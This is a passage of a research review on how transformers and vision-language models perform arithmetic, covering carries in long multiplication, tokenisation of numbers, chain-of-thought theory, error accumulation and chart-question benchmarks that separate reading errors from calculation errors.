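| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 | 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the digits from bottom to top gives 1692. The running sum is all a network needs from a column, because it determines both the digit and the new carry.

Some columns of a long multiplication are harder than others. Multiplying two four-digit numbers gives 16 partial products, which are concentrated in the middle columns. The last column of this table gives the largest carry that each column of the multiplication can receive, which occurs for 9999 × 9999.

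| Column | Partial products in the column | Largest carry in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (units) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 35 |
| 5 | 2 | 27 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 |
| 7 (leading digit) | 0 | 9 |

The units digit depends on only two input digits. The leading digit can depend on every input digit, because a carry can in principle travel all the way from the units column. In practice it reflects the size of the product, and the small partial products on the right rarely change it. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out an exact last digit and a rough size when adding 36 and 59, but a middle digit of a long product can't be derived from either. Column 3 uses all eight input digits directly, adds up four products, and needs a carry that depends on six more products, so the digit is wrong if that carry is off by one.

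### A small network that learned to multiply

Bai and colleagues trained very small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. With standard training, on questions and answers alone, a two-layer network got less than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

The network still got about 81% of the individual digits right. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leading digit quickly, and column 2 later. It never learned columns 3 to 6, and its accuracy was the same after 60 passes through the training data as after 13.

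Then the researchers trained the same two-layer design by a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included the intermediate steps between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the running total of 408. With each pass through the data, the researchers cut eight more tokens from the beginning of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got 100% of the test products right without writing any steps.

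Bai and colleagues compared the two networks by changing one input digit at a time and measuring how much each answer digit responded. In the network that failed, which had standard training, the middle digits of the answer barely responded to some of the input digits they depend on. In the successful network, the responses matched the column formula. Probes could also read each column's running sum from the successful network with far smaller errors than from the failed one.

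The successful network stores partial products and retrieves them later. It reads the digits of each factor starting from the units and writes the answer in the same order. For example, to produce the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, it needs three products from column 2 (3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18) and a carry from the columns to the right. Column 1 contributes 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, so the carry is 1, the running sum is 19 and the digit is 9.

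In the first layer, each attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side) attends to just one digit from each factor. It combines their vectors into a mixture that is distinct for each pair of digits, so the network can get the product from it. The head stores this mixture at the position the network is processing. For example, the pair a₂ and b₀ goes to the position where the network reads b₀, and the pairs a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ go to the position where it reads b₂. The network doesn't write these mixtures out as text. When it writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the relevant mixtures from those positions.

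The successful network also represents digits in circular patterns. In its final layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, like the two ends of a prism. The split between even and odd has a period of 2, and the positions around each pentagon have a period of 5. The researchers found no clear pattern in the network that failed.

If the network failed because it lacked the running sum, then teaching it the running sum directly should work without any written steps. Bai and colleagues tested this by attaching a simple readout to the second layer and, during training, penalising the network whenever the readout differed from the correct running sum for a column. For 47 × 36, the targets would be 42, 49, 16 and 1. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy. As the researchers say, the target is specific to multiplication, so the result is more useful as evidence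 of why the network failed than as a general remedy.

Their claim that a larger network doesn't help needs some qualification, because a 12-layer model is still small. They cite a 2023 result in which a model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95%. So scale seems to help eventually, but it is an inefficient way to learn something that fits in two layers.

### Carries and separators

Changing how the problem is written can also make a large difference. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million products of four-digit numbers, again with no written steps. The network got 1% right when the digits ran together and 89% when spaces separated them.

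They think the spaces help because a transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit of the answer must also work out the next one. A space holds no digit, so the network can devote that position to predicting the next digit. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the spaces also give the network more positions to calculate in, which could help for other reasons. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the 89% is the best of three training runs (the others reached 80% and 78%), while the version without spaces had a single run.

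The network learned the digits at the two ends first and worked inwards, with columns 3 and 4 last, as one would expect from the table of columns.

The network holds the carry as an angle on a ring at the position before each answer digit. To test this, Satariyan and colleagues took two problems with the same or nearly the same sum in column 3 but different carries, 5 in one and 10 in the other. They copied the internal vector at the space before that digit from one problem into the other. In 84% of cases, copying it after the fifth of the six layers changed the digit to the one the other carry would give. This result doesn't show whether the vector holds the carry or the running sum that includes it. For some other columns, the carry first appeared at the position for the neighbouring digit and moved from there.

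The remaining errors were almost always off by one, which is what a slightly wrong angle would produce. Unlike the bag of heuristics, this network has a carry with its own place and a traceable effect. Satariyan and colleagues don't see a contradiction, because the large models that Nikankin and colleagues studied never trained on a format that gives the carry its own place.

### How models split numbers into tokens

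The researchers in these experiments could choose how to write the digits. A general model has to work with the output of its tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

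*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that the number of digits in each token changes what a model has to learn. For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in a single forward pass. A model with single-digit tokens only has to produce the 5 and can leave the rest to later passes. That is easier, though not always by much. For 347 + 257, the first digit is 6 only because the units carry into the tens and the tens carry into the hundreds, so the model has to work out both carries before it writes anything.

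Long numbers are also hard to align. *IGC* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 56789 becomes 567 and 89. The token 123 stands for 1,230, while 567 stands for 56,700, so a token's value depends on the length of the number. If the groups started from the right, they would be 1 and 234, and 56 and 789, and the last tokens would line up by place value.

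Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also grouped digits from the left. Adding commas to the numbers, as in 1,234, made the groups start from the right, and accuracy on addition improved greatly. The errors with the usual grouping followed regular patterns, which suggests that the models use a systematic method that works poorly when the digit groups are misaligned. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites other experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic.

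The way numbers are split into tokens also influences whether a network develops circles. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition from scratch, circles emerged if the numbers spanned several tokens, because the network then had to work out what remained of the sum of each group of digits after carrying. If each number was a single token, other strategies worked too, and whether circles appeared depended on the details of training. Nikankin and colleagues note a related limit of their study, which is that all their models put several digits in one token, and models that read digits one at a time may calculate differently.

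For example, Llama 3.1 8B splits 1692, the product of 47 and 36, into the tokens 169 and 2. The network has one forward pass to produce the first token, which depends on all four partial products and every carry. The second token is much easier, since it is just the last digit of 7 × 6.

### Capacity and training

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that a middle digit depends on many inputs far away in the text. Wei (2026) disputes this part of their explanation in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the distance comes from writing the problem in a single row. In the school method, every step involves only neighbouring digits.

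To show this, Wei arranged all the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid. A network with 321 parameters then repeatedly applied the same small rule to every cell, moving each product to its column and passing carries along. It trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. But the comparison with a language model is not entirely fair, because the network receives the partial products ready-made and can take more steps for longer numbers, whereas a language model's forward pass always has the same number of layers. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid learned each single step perfectly but failed on numbers longer than those in training. According to Wei, the way a transformer spreads its attention depends on the size of the grid, so what it learned on small grids became noise on larger ones.

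The two sides largely agree, though, that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length. Wei accepts this and cites work in which Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by changing the training and the network's depth. Bai and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, since the same two-layer design got under 1%, 99% or 100% depending only on how they trained it. A network of that size can hold the whole method for multiplying four-digit numbers, so the obstacle is that ordinary training on questions and answers doesn't find it.

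That conclusion holds only for numbers up to a certain length. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so long enough factors will need more steps than the layers can provide, however good the training. Written reasoning gets around this limit by adding forward passes.

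## The view that writing out the steps is enough

By 2026, Kimi K2.5, a general model that does its own arithmetic, had outperformed every solver in the GeoQA line on school geometry. Supporters of written reasoning conclude that a model doesn't need a calculator if it has enough space to write out its steps.

Written steps serve as memory, as in the example of the two bars, and also let a model spend more computation on harder problems. A model that answers in one token gets one forward pass, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a ten-step word problem. If it writes 200 tokens first, it gets 200 extra passes. Nye and colleagues made this argument in 2021, when they introduced the scratchpad, a space for intermediate steps before the answer.

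The gains from writing out the steps are large. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three open models from 2024 the same 800 questions from each of several tests, once with room for only a short answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for steps. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

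| Model | GSM8K, direct (%) | GSM8K, with steps (%) | MATH, direct (%) | MATH, with steps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1 | 91.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.9 | 93.8 | 31.9 | 87.3 |

Increasing Qwen's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the accuracy of its direct answers by 15 to 17 points, but letting the small model write out steps raised accuracy by about 68 points. Direct accuracy also fell steadily as questions needed longer chains of calculation, while accuracy with steps barely changed.

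Writing out the steps adds little when a problem requires little calculation. It raised scores by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, and on a set of school science questions. On a coding test, it raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a theory to support this view in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They asked whether a transformer can calculate an expression such as (7 × 4 + 3) × 5 without writing out the steps. To keep the numbers small, they used only remainders after division by a prime number. If the prime is 11, then 7 × 4 = 28 becomes 6, and no number exceeds 10. A longer expression is therefore harder only because it has more operations.

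The written solution carries out one operation per line and copies the rest:

```
(7 × 4 + 3) × 5
= (6 + 3) × 5
= 9 × 5
= 1
```

Their proof that a direct answer must eventually fail treats the network as a circuit, a set of simple logic gates wired together. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from its input to its output. Two classes of problems matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some power of n. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates report whether most of their inputs are 1.
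- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. Each gate takes at most two inputs.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Theorists widely believe that NC1 is larger, and the theorem assumes that it is.

One forward pass through a fixed number of layers can only compute functions in TC0, provided that the numbers inside the network have realistic precision. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is an expression length at which every network within those limits fails on some expression.

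A network that writes out its steps avoids this limit. Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer that writes the whole solution correctly, and its width does not depend on the length of the expression. Attention copies the unchanged parts of the previous line, and the neurons look up the result of a single operation. Each token the network writes becomes part of its input, so the total depth of the calculation grows with the length of the solution.

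Small networks also learned to do this from examples. With a million training problems per task, three-layer transformers that wrote steps were almost perfect on expressions with four to six operations, on systems of equations and on two other tasks. Networks that answered directly, even deeper ones, mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. A three-layer network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

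### How many steps a model needs

The number of steps matters too. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can solve when the number of written steps grows at different rates with the input length.

| Steps | What the model can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
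| About n | Also any task in which the model updates one of a fixed set of states after each symbol |
| A power of n, such as n² | Every problem that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

Tracking five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them is a task of the third kind. A model that writes down the arrangement after every move only has to apply one move at a time. The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design, so they show what the architecture makes possible, not what a given model does.

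He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, used a version of the cups problem to test what a trained model can do without its steps. Each input was a series of rearrangements, and the answer was one of 60 possible results. For long inputs, no method of fixed depth does better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each move solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

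They proved that this is unavoidable on such tasks, however the model is trained. Replacing the steps with filler tokens does not help either, because the extra passes are useful only if the tokens carry intermediate results from one pass to the next.

Erasing the steps also hurt ordinary reasoning models. Open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 points on competition mathematics. Shuffling the sentences of the written reasoning did no harm, but shuffling its tokens was as bad as erasing everything. The reasoning usually contains the answer by the end, so the last pass only has to pick it out. Some of the loss is probably because these models have had little practice at answering without steps.

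The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, but school problems are short. Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt would have to be before a related theorem from 2024 guaranteed that Qwen2.5 7B fails, and found that the length would be a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The 68-point gain on word problems is therefore due to limits in what that particular model learned to do in one pass, not to the theorem.

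The theory also does not explain why models fail at long multiplication, because multiplying two numbers is in TC0. The school method takes more sequential steps as the factors grow, but a circuit can add all the partial products in parallel, so longer factors need a wider circuit but no extra depth. This fits the success of Bai and colleagues' two-layer network. Writing out the steps is one way around the training problem they identified.

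### Multiplication in text, images and sound

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same 10,000 multiplications as typed text, as pictures and, where possible, as speech. Some versions used numerals and others number words.

They measure difficulty with a load C, the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36, which has four digits and no zeros, C = 4 × 4 = 16. For 300 × 20, C is only 5 × 2 = 10, because the zeros make the problem easier. For two numbers without zeros, C is 36 if they have three digits each, 64 if they have four, and 100 if they have five. C is a rough guide to the work involved, not a count of operations. For example, 47 × 36 takes 4 partial products, plus carries and additions.

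The next table gives the load at which each model's fitted accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model | Typed numerals | Picture of numerals | Picture of number words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 |

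A load of about 50 corresponds to multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one. The better models reach 50% at a load slightly above that of multiplying two four-digit numbers. Speech made hardly any difference, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 54.0 and an audio version of GPT-4o at 53.1.

In separate perception checks, models read the numbers with over 99% accuracy in every format, even where they often got the product wrong, so misreading was not the main problem. The images were clean pictures of typed problems, though, and charts are much harder to read. Format also mattered for two models. Between typed numerals and pictures of words, Grok 4.20 lost 19 points of load and GPT-5.4 lost 8.

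Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. It made no errors up to C = 100, so the researchers extended the test to 400. Its accuracy began to fall only at around C = 360, the load of 1632178320 × 5683473970. It also wrote at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour per format, while the others took minutes.

This is the benchmark's best evidence that writing more can replace a calculator, but it does not isolate the effect of writing. Balter and colleagues do not say which models could reason before answering, and they leave tools to future work. The length of Gemini 3.1 Pro's output suggests that it worked through the problems in writing, while GPT-5.4 seems to answer directly. GPT-5.4's fitted accuracy is 99.5% at a load of 36 and 0.6% at 100, which matches the earlier finding that models without written steps can usually multiply three-digit numbers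 but not five-digit ones. Gemini may also be better at arithmetic, and the benchmark has no version of it that answers directly.

### How small errors add up

A long written calculation has many chances to go wrong. If each operation fails independently with probability p, a calculation with N operations is correct with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The table treats the loads 16, 100 and 360 as values of N.

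| Operations | 1% error per operation | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 360 | 3% | 70% | 96% |

With a 1% error rate per operation, a model that looks reliable on 47 × 36 almost never gets a ten-digit multiplication right. To get 99% of calculations with 360 operations right, it could make only about one error per 36,000 operations, a standard that ordinary software meets easily.

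Supporters of written reasoning can reply that the formula assumes the model never notices a mistake. A model that corrects nine out of ten mistakes cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which raises its chance of getting all 360 operations right from 3% to 70%. Written steps make this possible because the model can redo a line and compare the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's perfect record up to a load of 100 implies that its error rate, after any corrections, is far below 1%.

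The formula also fits the weaker models poorly. If GPT-5.4's errors were independent slips and its accuracy were 50% at a load of 69, it would get about 70% right at a load of 36 and 36% right at 100. Instead, its fitted accuracy is almost perfect at 36 and almost zero at 100. This steep drop looks more like a model reaching the limit of what it can do in a few passes.

### When a single step is too large

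Written steps help only if each one is small enough for the model to do in its head. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer networks, with about 10.6 million parameters apart from their token vectors, to write out arithmetic. One of them tried 983 × 43 by splitting both factors into hundreds, tens and units:

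```
900 × 40 = 36000
900 × 3  =  2700
 80 × 40 =  3200
 80 × 3  =   240
  3 × 40 =   120
  3 × 3  =     9
Sum: 36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992
```

Every partial product is right, but the sum should be 42,269. The network is off by 1,723 because it had to add six numbers without writing any intermediate sums, so for that step it was answering directly again.

Kasliwal proposes adding the numbers in pairs: 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and so on to 42,269. This is plausible but untested, and changing the layout would not be enough. The same network got 93% of additions right when the numbers had up to three digits, but none of 486 additions with four-digit numbers, which it had not seen in training. The pairs here include numbers with five digits. The network also chose its tokens partly at random during testing, which adds errors.

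Division shows how much the layout can matter. In an early format, the network had to guess large multiples of the divisor, and it solved 1 of 25 test divisions. Kasliwal then taught it school long division, one digit at a time. For 3024 / 6, it divides 30 by 6 and writes 5, brings down the 2 and writes 0, then brings down the 4, divides 24 by 6 and writes 4, which gives 504. With this format, the network solved 14 of the same 25 problems and 87% of a larger set of 300 with single-digit divisors. The order of the training examples also changed, so the layout may not account for all of the gain.

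Large models do not necessarily benefit from a prescribed method. Balter and colleagues trained small add-ons that made two Qwen3-VL models follow one of three ways to multiply: column by column, splitting a factor into parts, or rounding and then correcting. They tested each on 144 problems. In the smaller model, 114 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and 113 of those went from right to wrong. In the larger model, 117 of 121 did. An add-on that taught only the general layout of a written solution also hurt more answers than it helped. Each add-on was trained on fewer than 900 examples, so the results may not hold for longer training, but they show that a model's own method can work better than one researchers impose.

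Arithmetic is a minor cause of failure on ordinary mathematics problems, whose numbers are usually manageable. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, examined 583 wrong solutions that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for the MATH test. They found incorrect numerical calculations in 61 of them, or about 10%, so a calculator would have prevented few of these failures. Using a theorem where it does not apply (77 cases) and misreading figures and tables (69) were both more common.

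### Scores without tools

The strongest models now answer most questions about pictures and numbers without running code. The LessWrong post *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities* lists results from June 2026 for three of Anthropic's models on tests with charts and scientific figures. The table shows the scores without tools. The post labels the first score in each pair as the one with tools, but its commentary makes sense only if the first score is the one without tools.

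| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | Claude Mythos Preview (%) | Claude Mythos 5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChartQAPro | 69.4 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| ChartMuseum | not given | 80.7 | 85.9 |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | 80.4 | 82.4 | 88.9 |

ChartQAPro scores have nearly stopped rising, while scores on the other two tests rose by 5 to 7 points from one Mythos model to the next. All three tests depend on reading the picture as much as on calculating, so they don't measure arithmetic on its own. Models that write out their steps are good enough for many everyday charts but still unreliable on specialist ones, as Claude Fable 5.1's low score on Chartography without tools showed.

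### The cost of writing everything out

Even where written reasoning works, it takes a lot of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed at least ten times as much output as other models to multiply numbers that a calculator handles instantly. The format in Feng and colleagues' proof is also long, because every line copies what is left of the expression. Solving an expression with 10 operations takes about 100 tokens, not counting brackets and equals signs, and one with 100 operations takes about 10,000.

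One reply is that models can learn when to write out the steps. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, compared VL-Rethinker, a vision-language model whose training encourages long reasoning, with DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between reasoning and answering quickly. DualMind-VLM wrote about half as many steps per question (11.2 against 23.4) and was almost as accurate (66.3% against 66.6%). Kurtulush's results also suggest that models can skip the steps on most factual questions with little loss. Another reply is that training can move steps inside the network, as it did for Bai and colleagues' small multiplication model, but nobody has shown that this works for general models on hard problems.

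### Right answers that models abandon

A more serious objection is that a model can reach the right answer and then switch to a wrong one as it continues reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues tested five open vision-language models that write out their reasoning. They cut off each written solution after every line and added a sentence that made the model answer immediately. This showed when the right answer first appeared and whether the model kept it to the end.

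The next table compares each model's accuracy when it answered without steps, its accuracy after the full reasoning, and the accuracy it would have had if it had stopped at its first right answer. MathVerse and MathVista test mathematics with pictures. The researchers used AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with text-only models.

| Model and test | No steps (%) | Full reasoning (%) | Stopping at the first right answer (%) |
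| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-Eureka, MathVerse | 38.6 | 48.2 | 59.5 |
| VL-Rethinker, MathVista | 70.5 | 73.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |

On AIME, Qwen3 wrote 372 steps on average, but would have written about 30 if it had stopped at its first right answer. On *MATH-Vision*, a set of 3,040 competition problems with pictures from 16 branches of mathematics, stopping at the first right answer would have raised one model's accuracy by 23 points.

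These figures exaggerate what better stopping could achieve, because only someone who already knows the answer can stop at the first right one. The method also gives the model many tries, since it counts a correct guess at any line, even one the model had no good reason for. Caldarella and colleagues answer that chance should matter most in multiple-choice questions, yet models abandoned right answers more often when there were no options (24% against 11%). That makes pure luck an unlikely explanation. But a model can still mention the right number as one of several possibilities before working out which is correct.

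Cutting the reasoning short did not help. When the researchers stopped a model as soon as its answer had stayed the same for five lines, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which the model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Full reasoning was also more accurate than answering immediately in nearly every comparison, though by only a few points on several of the picture tests.

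Arithmetic errors rarely caused models to change their answers. The researchers had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, sort the abandoned answers by cause. Calculation errors accounted for 0% to 21% of them, depending on the model and test, and were never the largest group. The rest were errors in logic or in reading the picture. In one case, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. Its subtraction was correct, but the picture did not show two missing bricks there.

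## The view that most errors arise between the picture and the calculation

If models mostly go wrong between reading the picture and calculating, neither better vision nor a calculator is the main remedy. The evidence for this third view comes from experiments that test each step separately and from studies of what happens inside the models.

### Three tests of the same question

Wang and colleagues designed an experiment of this kind, called StateLens. Chart benchmarks usually start from a question, which leaves it unclear exactly which values a model needed to read. StateLens instead starts from two numbers, which software picks from the table behind a chart after checking that they match a second record of the same chart. The software then writes three questions about them: which is larger, how far apart they are, and what they add up to. For the two bars, 37 and 52, the sum is 89. The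 test set has 1,077 questions on 359 charts.

Each model gets every question in three forms, and all three prompts tell it not to explain its reasoning:

- Extract: the model sees the chart and the question, and reports the two values without answering.
- Solve: the model sees the question and the correct values as text, without the chart, and answers.
- Direct: the model sees the chart and the question, and answers at once.

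The researchers then classify each wrong direct answer. It is an extraction failure if the model also failed Extract, a solving failure if the model passed Extract but failed Solve, and a composition failure if the model passed both.

| Model | Extract (%) | Solve (%) | Direct (%) | Extract, then Solve (%) | Composition failures as a share of direct errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
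| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 75.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 99.5 | 65.6 | 90.6 | 72.4 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 65.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 90.7 | 75.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

Qwen3.5 gave 370 wrong direct answers, of which 97 were extraction failures, 5 were solving failures and 268 were composition failures. In four of the five models, solving failures made up only 1% to 3% of the errors, so exact arithmetic alone would have fixed almost none of them. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, they made up 23%.

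For the fifth column, the researchers pasted each model's own readings, mistakes included, into the Solve prompt. Without any training, accuracy was 11.6 to 25.0 points higher than with Direct. The only change was that the numbers were already written as text when the calculation started.

Imprecision could explain some composition failures. StateLens scores exactly, so an answer of 88 counts as wrong even if the model had good estimates of both bars. But rough estimates should usually be enough for a comparison, and the models fail at those too. Qwen2.5 gave wrong answers to 26.4% of the comparison questions for which it had passed both separate tests, and Molmo to 24.8%.

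Composition failures make up a smaller share of errors when the picture is harder to read. Wang and colleagues built similar questions about object counts in CLEVR's computer-drawn scenes. On these, composition failures made up 46.1% of Qwen2.5's errors and 17.7% of Molmo's. Molmo reported both counts correctly on only 20.9% of the questions, so most of its errors were extraction failures.

A harder set of questions produced an unplanned control. On questions that required combining three chart values or looking up a value in a small table, Qwen3.5 ignored the instruction to answer at once and wrote short calculations. It passed both separate tests on 218 of these questions and answered all 218 correctly. On questions that asked which of three groups of objects had the middle count, it passed both tests on 62 and got 47 of those wrong.

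Because the template questions and the ban on written steps are artificial, Wang and colleagues also annotated 443 human-written questions from ChartQA, the benchmark that supplied their charts, and let the models reason before answering. Composition failures made up 20 of Qwen2.5's 87 errors (23.0%) and 11 of Molmo's 83 (13.3%). The extraction test was stricter here because a model had to list every value the question might involve, which moves errors into the extraction class. Even so, the range of 40.2% to 75.6% describes small models answering template questions without written steps and is not an estimate for chart questions in general.

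### Six ways to train the same model

A written solution contains the values, a calculation and an answer, and it is longer than a bare answer. Any of these features could be the reason it repairs a composition failure. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues trained six small add-ons for the language part of each model, using the same questions in the same order and changing only the text that the model learned to write. The table gives accuracy on the chart questions, with the sum of the two bars as its example.

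| The model learns to write | What this isolates | Qwen2.5 (%) | Molmo (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 | the baseline | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| X, then 89 | whether extra tokens help | 85.2 | 75.9 |
| 89, then 37 and 52 | whether practice at reading helps when the values come too late to use | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| 37 and 52, then 89 | whether it helps to have the values in the text first | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| a sentence giving the two values, then 89 | whether prose works better than a list | 92.7 | 91.2 |
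| the same sentence, then 37 + 52 = 89, then 89 | whether a written calculation adds anything | 92.5 | 90.8 |

The placeholder X did not help, which agrees with the earlier result that filler tokens don't replace written steps. Writing the values after the answer also helped little, although it gave the model just as much practice at reading them. Large gains came only when the values came before the answer. On the chart questions, listing them first beat the better of those two controls by 6.0 to 11.9 points. Writing the values in prose worked no better than listing them.

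All three versions that put the values first repaired between 90.2% and 99.6% of the composition failures. But training on bare answers also repaired 58.5% to 82.5% of them on the chart questions, so ordinary training was enough to fix most of these failures in a model that answers at once. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the answer format. Similarly, the two-layer network learned to multiply four-digit numbers once it had the right training. Putting the values in the text repaired most of the remaining failures and caused fewer new mistakes.

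When a question needed only one operation, listing the values worked as well as writing out the full solution and used about half the tokens. On questions with three values and two operations, such as (a + b) − c, adding the written calculation to the values raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 68.4% to 83.5% and Molmo's from 68.7% to 82.8%, but Qwen3.5 gained only 1.7 points. In one example, Qwen2.5 listed all three values correctly but got the result wrong because it had to do both operations at once, much like Kasliwal's network with its sum of six numbers.

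Telling a model to read the values first, without writing them down, does not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues gave the five untrained models this instruction, accuracy fell in four and rose by one point in Qwen3.5.

Writing more before answering can also lower accuracy. On the 2,500 test questions of ChartQA itself, untrained Qwen3.5 got 86.7% right when it answered at once, 78.6% with a step-by-step prompt and 75.1% in its built-in reasoning mode. A prompt that told it to read the relevant values and then calculate corrected 131 wrong answers but made 513 right answers wrong.

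Wang and colleagues built Parallax to get the repairs that reasoning makes without the new errors it introduces. It prompts the model for a direct answer and a reasoned one, and keeps the direct answer unless the two disagree. In that case, a trained selector receives the chart and both answers, without the written steps, and picks one. Accuracy rose to 91.4%, with 125 repairs and 6 new errors.

### Shorter answers when the question is a picture

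In StateLens, the researchers told the models not to write steps. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that many models also skip the steps without being told to when a question arrives as a picture. They gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as an image of that text. The numbers are printed in the image, so the model has nothing to measure. The table shows results for five of the models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In the last column, the model first copied the text out of the picture and then solved the copy as a new question.

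| Model | Typed text (%) | Picture of the text (%) | Picture with a typed instruction (%) | Copied out, then solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the problem was given as a picture, and recovered the full loss when it copied the text out first. So it could both read the picture and solve the problem. Its answers were much shorter for pictures, averaging 32 characters compared with 617 for typed problems. Most of the models wrote answers to images that were 8.6 to 85 times shorter than their answers to typed problems. An answer of 32 characters is too short for a calculation with several steps, and small models do badly on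 these problems without steps.

Misreading explains little of the loss of accuracy. Across models and tests, the number of words a model copied wrongly correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.163). Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 wrong answers by cause. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of wrong answers on typed text and 16.7% on images, while the shares of reasoning and factual errors hardly changed.

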